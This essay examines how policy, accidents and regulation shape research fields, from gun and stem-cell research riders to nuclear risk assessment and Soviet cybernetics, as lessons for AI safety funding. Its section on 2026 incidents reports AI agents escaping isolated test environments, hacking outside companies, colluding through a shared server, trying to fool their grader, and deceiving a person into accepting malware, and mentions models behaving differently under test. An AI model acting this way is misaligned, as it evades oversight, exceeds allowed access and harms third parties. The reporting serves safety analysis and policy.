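In March 2018 Congress clarified, in a statement published with its spending bill, that the CDC could study the causes of gun violence. Stephanie Murphy, a Democratic congresswoman from Florida, said this essentially repealed the restriction. Researchers who spoke to PolitiFact for *Spending bill's gun research line* thought she was overstating the change, because the rider stayed in the law and the bill set aside no money for the research. The 2020 budget gave the CDC and the NIH $25 million between them for this research. The House had voted for $25 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Firearms-Related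 Appropriations Riders* (2019).

Research resumed while the rider was still in force, which suggests that officials' caution and the lack of funding had done more to stop it than the rider's wording. The CDC now interprets the rider as barring political action and other activities meant to influence particular gun laws. Gun Owners of America's *Stop Funding Anti Gun Research* quotes that interpretation, accuses the CDC and the NIH of violating the rider anyway, and calls for the funding to end.

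CDC gun research is still insecure. In March 2025 its supporters in Congress were defending the CDC's Injury Center, which had received $761 million the year before, against possible cuts by the Trump administration. *Could Republican Cuts End CDC Funding For Gun Research?* (2025), published on the pro-gun website Bearing Arms, supported the cuts. An administration could end much of the research by closing the centre, without changing the rider.

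### Embryonic stem cells

Human embryonic stem cells can develop into any of the more than 200 cell types in the body, so researchers hope to use them to repair damaged tissue. The usual way of obtaining them destroys an embryo a few days old. Opponents objected to destroying embryos, though they accepted that the cells existed and that scientists could learn from them.

Dickey also gave his name, along with Roger Wicker, a Republican from Mississippi, to the Dickey–Wicker Amendment. Since 1996 this rider has barred federal money for research that creates or destroys human embryos. When James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin isolated the first human embryonic stem cells in 1998, he used money from Geron, a biotechnology company.

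The health department's chief lawyer then advised that the rider still allowed the government to pay for research on stem cells that somebody else had obtained with private money, because stem cells are not embryos. This was the narrowest possible reading of Dickey's rider on embryos, although the CDC, part of the same department, had read his rider on guns as broadly as possible. The NIH wanted to fund stem-cell research and scientists were lobbying for it, which probably explains the difference better than the wording of either rider.

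The NIH invited applications for stem cell research grants in 2000 but had awarded none when George W. Bush took office. In August 2001 Bush announced a compromise that allowed federal funding for research on existing stem cell lines but not for creating or studying new ones. The policy did not restrict state or private funding.

Opponents of President Bush's restrictions on funding for embryonic stem cell research called them a ban, although his administration was the first to fund research on these cells, with about $24 million in 2005. Mouse cells had contaminated most of the cell lines approved for federal funding, which made them much less useful for treating patients. Scientists who also worked on new lines had to keep a separate laboratory for them. In *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, Fred Gage of the Salk Institute told The Scientist that he was limiting his work in the field because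 it took time and resources from everything else.

Several states approved their own funding. Californians voted in 2004 to spend $3 billion over ten years, far more than the federal government was spending. But no state paid for research projects until New Jersey did in December 2005, and by 2007 researchers had received only a small part of what the states had approved. Other states restricted research, and Louisiana banned the destruction of embryos for any purpose.

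President Obama lifted Bush's date limit in March 2009, and the NIH approved the first new embryonic stem cell lines that December. The Dickey–Wicker rider remained, so federal money could pay for studying the new lines but not for making them. Opponents sued, and in 2010 a judge briefly stopped the funding.

### Measuring the cost of the 2001 rule

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the rule's effect on American research. They started from 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells that the NIH had listed in June 2001, before Bush announced his decision. For each year up to 2007, they counted how many later papers cited these 16, separating those with a corresponding author in the United States from the rest. For comparison, they did the same for 51 important papers on RNA interference, a method of switching genes off, to which the Bush rule did not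 apply. Both fields had taken off in the United States in 1998 and seemed about equally exciting, and few laboratories worked in both.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that American and foreign papers each cited the core work in each field 100 times a year before the rule. Afterwards, American citations rise to 120 in stem-cell research and 160 in RNA interference, while foreign citations rise to 200 in both. A before-and-after count would show American stem-cell research growing by 20 per cent, which would hide any harm from the rule. The American figure is 40 per cent below the foreign one in stem-cell research, but it is also 20 per cent below in RNA interference, which had no such rule, because other countries were catching up in science generally. Dividing the American-to-foreign ratio in stem-cell research, 0.6, by the ratio in RNA interference, 0.8, gives 0.75, so the loss due to the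 rule is 25 per cent.

After adjusting for each paper's age and popularity, Furman and his colleagues estimated that American research building on the core papers was about 51 per cent below the expected level in 2001 and 59 per cent below in 2002 and 2003. From 2004 to 2007 it was 29 per cent below on average, and by 2007 they could no longer detect a difference.

The 25 leading American research universities recovered almost completely after 2003, but other American institutions recovered only in part. The rich universities could raise private money. Harvard, for example, founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors two years later. Papers written with foreign colleagues fell only in 2001, while purely American papers fell most. The Scientist's *Stem Cell Research's Reversal of Fortune* presents the argument that the rule increased funding by provoking states,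 companies and charities into paying. Total funding may have increased, but that was little help to scientists at universities without rich donors.

The figure for 2001 is hard to explain by the rule. Bush announced the rule in August, and Furman and his colleagues assume that a project takes six months to a year to reach publication, so nearly all of that year's papers were already under way. They attribute the figure to uncertainty about funding after the 2000 election, but that election was not settled until December, so something else may have contributed. The estimates are also relative to foreign research, and some of the American shortfall may reflect extra spending in countries such as Singapore and Britain. When the researchers used other kinds of stem-cell research for comparison instead of RNA interference, they found a clear loss only in 2002 and 2003. They had a good reason to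 prefer RNA interference, since scientists who gave up on embryonic cells could easily move to animal or adult ones.

The evidence for a temporary loss concentrated in less wealthy universities therefore seems strong, though the exact size of the loss is less certain. AI safety research also has rich private funders, so a federal restriction on it would probably do the most harm to universities that those funders don't know.

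### The Mansfield Amendment and American cybernetics

In 1969 Congress passed a restriction named after Senate Majority Leader Mike Mansfield. It allowed the Defense Department to fund only research with "a direct and apparent relationship" to a specific military function. Congress loosened the wording a year later. Mansfield wanted civilian agencies to pay for general science and had nothing against cybernetics in particular.

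American cybernetics depended heavily on military money. According to *Technological Innovations*, a web history, the field was based in the 1950s at two military-funded laboratories, one at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the other at the University of Illinois. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist from Vienna, founded the Illinois laboratory, called the Biological Computer Laboratory, in the late 1950s with money from the Navy and the Air Force. His group worked mainly on artificial neural nets, which are networks of simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells.

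By the 1970s von Foerster could no longer raise research funds. The laboratory began shutting down in 1975, and he retired the next year at 65 with no successor. *A Brief History of the BCL*, by the historian Albert Müller (2000), traces the laboratory's history to the end of its funding. When Müller asked him about it, von Foerster tended to blame himself. In a later account, Müller writes that this explanation was incomplete and credits Stuart Umpleby, who had studied at Illinois, with pointing to the Mansfield Amendment.

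The amendment can't be the whole explanation, because AI researchers at MIT also depended on defence money and their laboratory survived. They could plausibly promise the armed forces something useful, such as programs for planning or interpreting images. Von Foerster's group had turned towards social questions, which were harder to present as military work. The field's association with communism since the scare of the early 1960s may also have hurt it. A civilian agency could have replaced the military money but did not, perhaps because few of its reviewers worked in such a small field.

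The senators who voted for the amendment had probably never heard of the laboratory. A general rule can therefore end a field that has few funders. Embryonic stem-cell research, by contrast, survived a rule written specifically to limit it.

### Political approval of grants since August 2025

President Trump's executive order of 7 August 2025, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (Federal Register, 2025), changed how federal agencies choose which research to fund. A senior appointee, usually someone the administration has chosen, must approve an agency's calls for proposals. Scientists may still review applications, but only as advisers. An appointee or deputy then discusses the applications with the reviewers or agency staff and checks that each award fits the agency's priorities and the national interest. The appointee may not "routinely defer" to the reviewers. Awards must, where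 applicable, "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities".

Appointees also review existing grants every year. Agencies have to rewrite grant terms, as far as the law allows, so that they can end a grant "for convenience", meaning without accusing the researcher of wrongdoing.

Trump complained in the order that scientists can't reproduce many federally funded results and that the same applicants keep winning grants. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, later said that fewer grants aimed at unconventional ideas. Reviewers do sometimes reject good work because it is unfamiliar, so an appointee who can overrule them might help a disputed field. But the appointee could also refuse the field all its grants, and a change of government could reverse the decision.

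The order does not mention AI safety research. The closest it comes is a complaint that the National Science Foundation (NSF) spent millions on AI tools for censoring social media. Applicants can't know whether the appointee they get will see alignment research as part of American leadership in AI or as an obstacle to it.

In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed adding similar powers to the rules for all federal grants. Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) reports almost half a million responses and threats to sue. Congress then used a rider in a temporary spending law, signed on 2 September, to stop the budget office from adopting the rule or anything substantially similar until 11 December, according to *OMB Reaches For Congress’s Purse Strings But December Is Coming* by the Washington law firm Akin.

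Later that month, reports emerged that the White House was planning a separate order to let appointees block NIH grants. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, objected, and the White House reportedly backed down within days. But in November more than 100 organisations told Congress that other agencies were circumventing the rider. Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (2026) reports that the NSF and the Education Department had proposed rules like the blocked one, and that several more agencies were adopting parts of it. The rider also leaves the 2025 order in place.

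### Terminated grants and the courts

The NSF had begun ending grants before Trump signed the order. By 21 May 2025 it had terminated 1,752 grants worth $1.4 billion, according to *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants* by COSSA, an association of social scientists. Nearly half came from the directorate for science education. In *Updates on Priorities* (2025), the NSF named diversity programmes, environmental justice and misinformation as subjects it had stopped supporting, and said it would not consider appeals.

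Some of the terminated projects concerned harm from AI. *Federal science cuts roil university labs*, an Associated Press report in the Indianapolis Business Journal, mentions work on helping people recognise AI-generated fakes and a study of how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder lost a grant for teaching people about AI. Miller and Zimmer report in *National Science Foundation terminates hundreds of active research awards* that the NSF gave her no explanation, and that she guessed the reason was the word "misinformation" in her summary.

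Truthout's opinion article *Don't Be Fooled* reports that a group of researchers sued the NIH in September 2026, claiming that it screens grants for 235 disfavoured terms. The NSF denies having a list of words to avoid. If applicants believe that such lists exist, they will change their vocabulary, as Soviet computer engineers did when they wrote "storage" instead of "memory".

Courts have given researchers partial protection. On 23 June 2025 a federal judge in California ordered the NSF to restore grants to University of California researchers while their lawsuit, *Thakur v. Trump*, continued. On 10 September a judge in Washington declined to block more than $1 billion of NSF cuts. By then the agency had ended nearly 2,000 grants and reinstated 420, according to The Guardian's *Judge allows Trump to cut more than 1bn* (2025).

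Winning in court did not always protect a grant. In April 2026 the NSF suspended 18 grants at Berkeley, alleging that researchers had not properly disclosed foreign funding. The researchers said they had received none. Ross (2026) found in *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* that the California judge had previously restored two of these grants. Ross, who helps run a database of cancelled grants, thinks the agency was looking for ways around the courts. Suspensions don't appear in public grant records, so nobody outside the government has a full count.

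### Whether the cuts target AI safety research

The NSF's main programme in the field was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, which it ran with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, another foundation. In 2023 the agency announced $10.9 million in awards for research on making AI systems safe and resilient. No terminations of these awards are known, although the NSF has not updated its public list since June 2025. The agency has archived the call for proposals, but it also archives calls that have ended normally. In September 2025, after Trump's order, it gave the National Academy of Sciences a small EAGER grant of $250,000 to draw up a research agenda for AI security.

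The NSF ended grants on bias and AI-generated deception because of their connection with diversity or misinformation, and apparently not because they dealt with AI. If "AI safety" means only alignment, dangerous capabilities and catastrophic risk, there is little evidence that the terminations were aimed at the field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer a broader definition that includes harms such as bias and deception, and on that definition the government has already targeted part of the field.

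Other measures affected AI research by accident. When the NSF suspended grants at the University of California, Los Angeles, in 2025, it stopped six under its Robust Intelligence programme and eleven on the physics of the space around the Earth, so the target was evidently the university. The NSF also declined to renew an AI institute for weather research led by the University of Oklahoma, which had received about $20 million over five years. It gave no clear reason and said that AI institutes were still a key part of the administration's strategy, according to FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding*.

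Kratsios told a House committee in July 2026 that federal research funding would fall in 2027, as Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. When members asked him about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the government was holding up, he said he didn't know the details. Congress can still change the total, and it has so far refused the administration's proposed cuts to the NIH.

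The administration has tried to spare AI research from cuts. Its 2026 budget request kept AI research funding level while cutting climate and social science, and the $5 billion that Kratsios promised is for using AI in scientific research. An astronomer can spend that money on a model that sorts galaxies, but none of it has to be spent on testing whether models behave as intended. CAISI, which was called the US AISI until June 2025, has a budget separate from these grants.

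A university group that studies alignment may therefore lose its federal support even though no official has objected to alignment research. Its application may sit in a queue, or its university may be in a dispute with the White House. Historians could need years to work out whether policy was responsible, as they did with von Foerster's laboratory.

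## How accidents and regulation create demand for safety research

Probabilistic risk assessment gained more standing from a nuclear reactor accident than from a favourable expert review. The method estimates how often an accident will happen by multiplying the frequencies and probabilities of the failures that lead to it. Qualified people disputed its worth throughout the 1970s, much as they now dispute the worth of AI safety research. In January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the summary of a study that had applied the method to reactor accidents. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and official inquiries urged the NRC to make more use of the method.

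### How the method works

Suppose a reactor's main cooling pump fails once in 1,000 years, its backup fails once in every 100 times it is needed, and a second backup fails once in every 10. An accident requires all three to fail, so its frequency is 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 per year, or once in a million years. Engineers can't observe a reactor long enough to check this figure directly, but they can test the pumps.

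A real plant has far more parts, so analysts draw a fault tree, a diagram that starts with the accident and works back to everything that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities when several things must all go wrong. If any one of them is enough, they add the probabilities, which is approximately right when the probabilities are small. The nuclear industry borrowed fault trees from the Minuteman missile programme in the 1960s.

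Multiplying in this way is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose that one crew maintains both backup pumps, and that half of the first pump's failures come from a mistake the crew has made on both. The first pump still fails once in 100 demands and the second once in 10, so testing each pump separately would not detect the shared mistake. But the mistake disables both pumps once in 200 demands, so the accident now happens about once in 180,000 years, more than five times as often as first calculated. A third backup would hardly help if the crew made the same mistake on it, because the shared mistake alone would cause an accident every 200,000 years.

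Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it had already contributed to the error in one official estimate. In 1965 a contractor for the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, calculated that a reactor would have a catastrophic accident between once in 100 million years and once in 10 million billion years. The second figure is about 700,000 times the age of the universe. *WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the NRC, reports that the AEC recognised the numbers as far too optimistic and blamed much of the error on common causes.

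### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The AEC had wanted those probabilities to make earlier findings about reactor accidents less alarming. A 1957 report had described the consequences of a worst-case accident, but the likelihood of one was unknown, and some of the experts consulted had refused to give any number. A 1965 update found even worse consequences because reactors had become larger, and the AEC decided not to publish the update.

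In 1970 Mike Gravel, a senator from Alaska who opposed nuclear power, asked to see the update. The AEC refused but promised a new study. Stephen Hanauer, an AEC adviser who had doubted the method, recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead it. Rasmussen warned that they might not have enough data for accurate results, but Hanauer thought they might have to learn by trying. More than 50 people worked on the study for about three years. Meanwhile, Congress abolished the AEC because promoting an industry conflicted with regulating it, and gave its regulatory role to the new NRC. The NRC published the Reactor Safety Study in October 1975.

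Rasmussen's team estimated that serious accidents were more frequent than experts had thought but that most would do less harm. They also found that small leaks of cooling water mattered more than the large pipe breaks designers had concentrated on. The AEC's last chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, had already presented the first estimates to Congress, likening the chance of a major accident to that of drawing four of a kind twice at poker. The comparison was misleading because anyone can calculate poker odds exactly, whereas Rasmussen's team had studied two reactors and had little data on many of the failures.

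In 1977 Morris Udall, who chaired a House committee, asked the NRC for a new summary because the published one exaggerated how certain the results were. The NRC instead commissioned a technical review from seven experts led by the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) strongly endorsed the method, which they thought had made the study of reactor safety more rational and could estimate risk wherever there were enough data. But they found that the team had understated its uncertainties, assumed unrealistically smooth evacuations, and dealt badly with earthquakes, fires and human error. The claims in the executive summary were much stronger than the main report could support.

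The NRC made a similar distinction in its statement of 18 January 1979, which its chairman sent to Congress that day (Hendrie, 1979). It withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and agreed that the study had not had proper peer review. It also warned against relying uncritically on absolute risk figures, but still credited the study with important insights.

According to an archive entry that the NRC (2024) released decades later, the agency told one correspondent that it had accepted the Lewis report but had not withdrawn support for the study. Few people outside the agency noticed the distinction. The *New York Times* headline was "Nuclear Agency Revokes Support for Safety Study", and *Nuclear Reactors*, a television programme from The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, told viewers that some of the government's reassurance about nuclear safety had been unfounded.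 The agency's own staff seem to have been no more reassured than the public. Tom Murley, later a senior NRC official, remembered a "chilling effect".

The method had lost its standing with the people who wrote the rules, but it still had a funder in Saul Levine, who had helped to lead the Reactor Safety Study and was now the NRC's director of research. He had considerable freedom to choose projects and had begun trying to fill the gaps that the reviewers found. Wellock (2011), in *The Reactor Safety Study*, writes that the method was then dead for two months, which is probably too strong.

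### What Three Mile Island vindicated

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps in one of the cooling systems at Three Mile Island's second reactor stopped. The backup pumps did not work because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. A relief valve opened as designed to reduce the pressure, but then stuck open while the control panel indicated that it had closed. Cooling water escaped through the valve, and the operators, misled by their instruments, turned off pumps they needed. Part of the core melted. The containment building held, and the public received no significant dose of radiation.

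The accident fitted well with the Reactor Safety Study's findings that small leaks and operator error were important causes of meltdowns, and with its prediction that severe damage to a core would usually stay contained. But Rasmussen's team had not foreseen the actual sequence of events. They had analysed a similar type of reactor from a different manufacturer, and their analysis did not include operators switching off pumps because they misread a meter. Lewis's group had criticised the study's treatment of human error only six months earlier, so the accident supported the critics as well as the study.

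The accident could not confirm the study's estimates of how often accidents happen. Suppose, for illustration, that analysts expect one meltdown in 20,000 years of reactor operation, and the country's reactors have run for a combined 500 years. The chance that a meltdown has happened by then is only 2.5 per cent. If one has, either the industry was unlucky or the estimate was too low, so a real accident tends to count against a low estimate of the risk. The NRC's 1990 assessment of five plants gave the study's numbers better support. It used 15 more years of data and produced similar results, though the plants looked somewhat safer.

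A presidential commission and the NRC's own special inquiry nevertheless recommended the method, mainly because it was the best available way to find out how serious accidents could start. By 1982, according to Wellock, the NRC's chairman considered it important for licensing, judging new designs, and deciding what to research and inspect. Most of the new studies Levine wanted began soon after the accident. One national laboratory studied earthquakes and another studied fires and human error, all among the weaknesses Lewis's group had listed. The electricity industry paid for its own study of human error.

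The accident opened a policy window, and the method's supporters were ready with a finished study, a review that endorsed the technique, and a list of next steps. If the reactor had melted down in 1969, an inquiry could have asked for better risk estimates, but nobody would have known how to produce them. If the accident had involved something the study had dismissed, the same inquiries might have discredited the method. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recalls that the project came close to a fiasco, and warns that its eventual success has made that outcome look inevitable.

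Although the accident helped, the method took another 16 years to become general policy. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2021) treats the years from Three Mile Island to 1995 as one period of development. In August 1995, 20 years after the study, the NRC announced that it would use the method more in all its regulation, "to the extent supported by the state of the art", and alongside its older rules.

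### The AI agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software weaknesses. It ran them with reduced safeguards, inside isolated virtual computers meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models reached the internet anyway, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without any person directing the attack.

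Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, each a model working on its own task, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for clues at Hugging Face about how to fool the program that marked their answers. According to OpenAI, that program did not make the check they were trying to defeat, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

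The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and agreed to let the company remove non-public information. They report that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not check OpenAI's own report, so the two accounts do not fully confirm each other.

OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they all got software packages from the same internal server and used it to post messages to each other. This was a common-cause failure, so an analyst who estimated each agent's chance of escaping alone and multiplied those chances would have badly underestimated the risk of hundreds escaping together.

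OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which models had broken into real systems at a total of three organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. The oldest of the three models involved carried on after recognising that a target was real. The second suspected that it was on the real internet but then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, and the newest stopped when it found evidence that its target was real. Anthropic acknowledges that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

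Anthropic at first called these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) kept the operational explanation but added two alignment problems: the models had interpreted evidence to suit what they already believed, and they had been willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The explanation affects what needs funding, because companies need more security engineers and hardly any new science if a badly configured network explains everything, but researchers need to study how training made the models reckless if it did.

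Anthropic tested the second explanation by training a model on 80 flawed tasks that rewarded cheating. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. This is decent evidence that flawed training can produce such behaviour, but it does not show that flawed training caused the real incidents. Anthropic thinks other causes contributed.

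More disclosures followed in the autumn. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes an incident during a test by Britain's AISI, a government body founded to make AI safer. In the test, an Anthropic model created fake identities to press a real person into accepting malicious software. Critics could fairly say that safety testing had itself caused harm. The testers could answer that they had found the behaviour, in a model running without its usual safeguards, before someone with worse intentions did.

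Like Three Mile Island, the incidents confirmed part of what safety researchers had predicted. They had warned for years about systems that cheat to get high scores or gather resources. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access for the group. But the agents were still trying to pass a test, and Anthropic found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The reports don't settle the dispute over human extinction, but they make it much harder to argue that loss of control over AI agents is purely hypothetical.

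### Which government decisions followed from the incidents

The clearest case is the lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's public nuisance and unfair competition laws. The suit concerns the attack on Hugging Face, which Bonta called one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) lists monitoring, secure test environments and $2,500 per violation among the remedies he wants. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. If Bonta wins, OpenAI may have to pay for better ways of monitoring agents, although no public money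 would go to research.

Canada's government began a review after Transluce, a research organisation, reported that AI agents had apparently tried and failed to hack the website of Canada's national archive. Transluce could not confidently say whose agents they were.

In November OpenAI signed agreements for METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* links the agreements to pressure over the incidents, while OpenAI links them to its promises under the White House accord. Both probably contributed, and their effects would be hard to separate.

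The incidents had not brought new money to the main American testing body by November. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that CAISSI, the former US AISI, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, which members of Congress had been asking about since August. Even OpenAI had urged policymakers to give it more money. Four months is a short time in government budgeting, so the money may still come, but this shows that an alarming accident is not enough to produce it quickly.

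After the Three Mile Island accident, official inquiries produced instructions for the regulator. People outside government have asked for something similar for AI. In *Out of Bounds*, published by CSIS, Mehta (2026) argued that the attack had exposed deep flaws in how the United States oversees AI. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, called for a congressional investigation that would lead to regulation. President Trump has commissioned a report on AI's risks from his council of science advisers, but the council may not recommend any particular research.

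Not all government action that followed the incidents was a response to them. Britain announced a funding package in October 2026, but it had been paying for AI safety research since 2023, so the timing alone does not show that the incidents were the reason. The European Union's power to enforce its rules on the most capable models began that August, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, but legislators had fixed the date two years earlier.

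### How legal duties create a market for research

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them as a malicious user would, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break them.

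A company facing a fine needs evidence that the regulator will accept. Suppose it has to show that a model would not help a novice make a biological weapon. It needs a test, an estimate of how often the test is wrong, and people qualified to run it. If no good test exists, the company has to develop one or pay someone else to. The regulator also needs staff who can tell a sound test from one that merely suits the company, and they will often come from the same small group of researchers.

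American states have imposed different duties. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't prescribe a particular test. Illinois will require audits from 2028. Audits create demand for another kind of research, into what counts as adequate evidence, because two competent auditors who examine the same company should reach roughly the same conclusion and can't do so without that research.

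The threat of regulation can have a similar effect. After Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry launched a research programme on severe accidents. By 1984 its researchers had concluded that such accidents were extremely unlikely and would release much less radioactive material than earlier studies had estimated. Bartel describes these conclusions as an effort to prevent new rules. The research may still have been good, but the companies paying for it had a strong interest in what it found. An AI developer that pays for tests of its own model is in the same position.

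Legal duties also create demand only for research that helps a company comply. A developer has an obvious reason to fund a quick test for a risk that the law names, but less reason to fund a slow attempt to understand how models form goals, unless the regulator will accept the results as evidence.

### Whether mandated tests help the science

The history of reactor regulation supports both the hope that required tests improve a science and the fear that they stop it from developing. On the hopeful side, reactor operators had to report faults and mishaps to the regulator, and the reports became data that no laboratory could have produced. For a study published in 1982, analysts screened 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979, examined 529 in detail, and identified 52 significant events. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes how they then estimated how close each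 event had come to damaging a reactor's core, which is the kind of information Rasmussen's team had badly needed.

The older safety rules had directed engineers' attention to the wrong accidents. The Atomic Energy Commission required designers to show that a plant could survive a list of "credible" accidents, chosen by engineering judgement. The most severe was a large pipe break, so companies and regulators spent much of their effort on large breaks and neglected the small leaks that turned out to matter more. Requirements were also slow to change. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study identified a complete loss of electrical power as an important danger, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not issue a rule about it until 1988.

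The NRC adopted probabilistic risk assessment fairly cautiously, encouraging wider use as the method improved and keeping the older rules as a safeguard in case its estimates were wrong. That seems a sensible way to adopt an immature science, but it took two decades. The design of existing reactors changed little in that time, whereas AI companies release new models every few months.

Fixing a test in law is riskier for AI than for reactors. Some models, unlike reactor pumps, can recognise a test and behave differently during it. Developers can also train a model, deliberately or not, to do well on a test they know in advance. The tests themselves can also be dangerous. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack, and 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Anthropic now asks outside testers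 to confirm that every task is solvable, and to tell a model that it *should not* use the internet instead of telling it that there is no internet. A law that had copied the best-known testing methods of early 2026 could have required some of the practices that contributed to the incidents.

Laws that require companies to report incidents and justify their safety claims, but let them choose the tests, seem better for the science than laws that name a test. Companies can then choose the easiest test, so this approach works only if the regulator has the expertise to reject a weak one. The EU's law requires "standardised protocols" that reflect "the state of the art". These requirements can conflict, because a protocol usually becomes standard by staying the same long enough for everybody to adopt it.

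A legal limit on estimated risk would be even worse while the methods for estimating it are this uncertain. A developer that had to show a risk below one in a million could reach that figure by assuming that its safeguards fail independently. Neither the developer nor the regulator could easily check that assumption before an accident.

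## What happens to a field after the state adopts it

By 1967 the Soviet Academy of Sciences had cybernetics sections for chemistry, transport and justice. The mathematicians who defended cybernetics in 1955 had presented it as one new science, but official approval gave many others a reason to change it. Researchers in other subjects relabelled their work to share its protection. Government agencies redefined the field to fit their existing aims, and established institutions obstructed the parts that threatened them. Much the same happened to nanotechnology in the United States, where researchers did not risk prison over how they labelled their work.

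### Berg's council and the party programme

In 1959 the Academy founded a Council for Cybernetics under Aksel' Berg, the admiral and radar engineer who had asked Kitov for a report on Western computing. The Academy at first divided the subject into eight sections: mathematics, engineering, economics, computers, biology, linguistics, reliability theory and a "special" section for military work.

In October 1961, just before a party congress, the council published *Cybernetics in the Service of Communism*, a volume that proposed uses for computers in biology, medicine, factories, transport and economic planning. Baltic Worlds recounts that the congress then adopted a party programme that promised wide use of cybernetics in many of the same areas. Khrushchev told the delegates that this was imperative, although nobody had settled what the word "cybernetics" covered.

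Leading Soviet mathematicians disagreed about how to define cybernetics. Andrei Kolmogorov wanted to base the field on information, Andrei Markov on networks of probable causes, and Lyapunov on set theory. In June 1962 about 1,000 specialists, including philosophers, linguists and physicians, met in Moscow and adopted an official definition broad enough to cover a nervous system, a steelworks or a ministry. According to Peters, they called cybernetics the science that "deals with the purposeful control of complex dynamic systems".

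### Why geneticists became cyberneticians

Lysenko and his followers still had great power over Soviet biology in the early 1960s, so geneticists called their subject "biological cybernetics" and described genes as units of hereditary information. Structural linguists, whose approach had been suspect under Stalin, took up "cybernetic linguistics". Physiologists who disagreed with Pavlov's followers practised "physiological cybernetics", and mathematical economists practised "economic cybernetics".

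The new names helped partly because Berg's council was outside the control of the people who had suppressed these subjects. Geneticists who went to the biologists for support were likely to meet Lysenko's allies, but at the council they were more likely to meet mathematicians. Lyapunov also edited a series of volumes on cybernetics that included genetics papers. Critics who objected to "hereditary information" now had to attack a science that the party had endorsed.

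The relabelling was only partly a disguise. Heredity can be described as the copying of information, and linguists were working with programmers on machine translation. *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (Gerovitch, 2002) describes Soviet cybernetics as a social movement whose followers used computer models and exact language to challenge the old authorities in science, economics and politics. Many who borrowed the name probably believed in at least some of this.

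After the Soviet state adopted cybernetics, the word came to mean very little. The sections of 1967 included psychology and energy systems as well as chemistry, transport and justice. Legal scholars hoped that "judicial cybernetics" would make their concepts as exact as those of physics. Igor Poletaev, who had written an early Soviet book on cybernetics, complained in 1964 that it was turning into an "all-encompassing science of sciences" and losing any subject of its own. The geneticist Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky even used the word to mean a mix-up, telling Lyapunov it was "a complete cybernetics" when he put a letter in the wrong envelope.

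Gerovitch writes that by the end of the 1960s Soviet cybernetics had become a "shallow fashionable trend". Peters finds that by the 1970s little united the field except its name and a common interest in computer modelling, and in the 1980s "informatics" replaced it. He also warns against calling the episode a failure, because nobody knows how Soviet science would have developed without it.

State adoption was fairly clearly a success for the geneticists. They regained their official standing after Lysenko's fall in the mid-1960s and could call their subject genetics again. Those who had wanted a general science of control lost, because officials could no longer tell their work from anything else that involved a computer.

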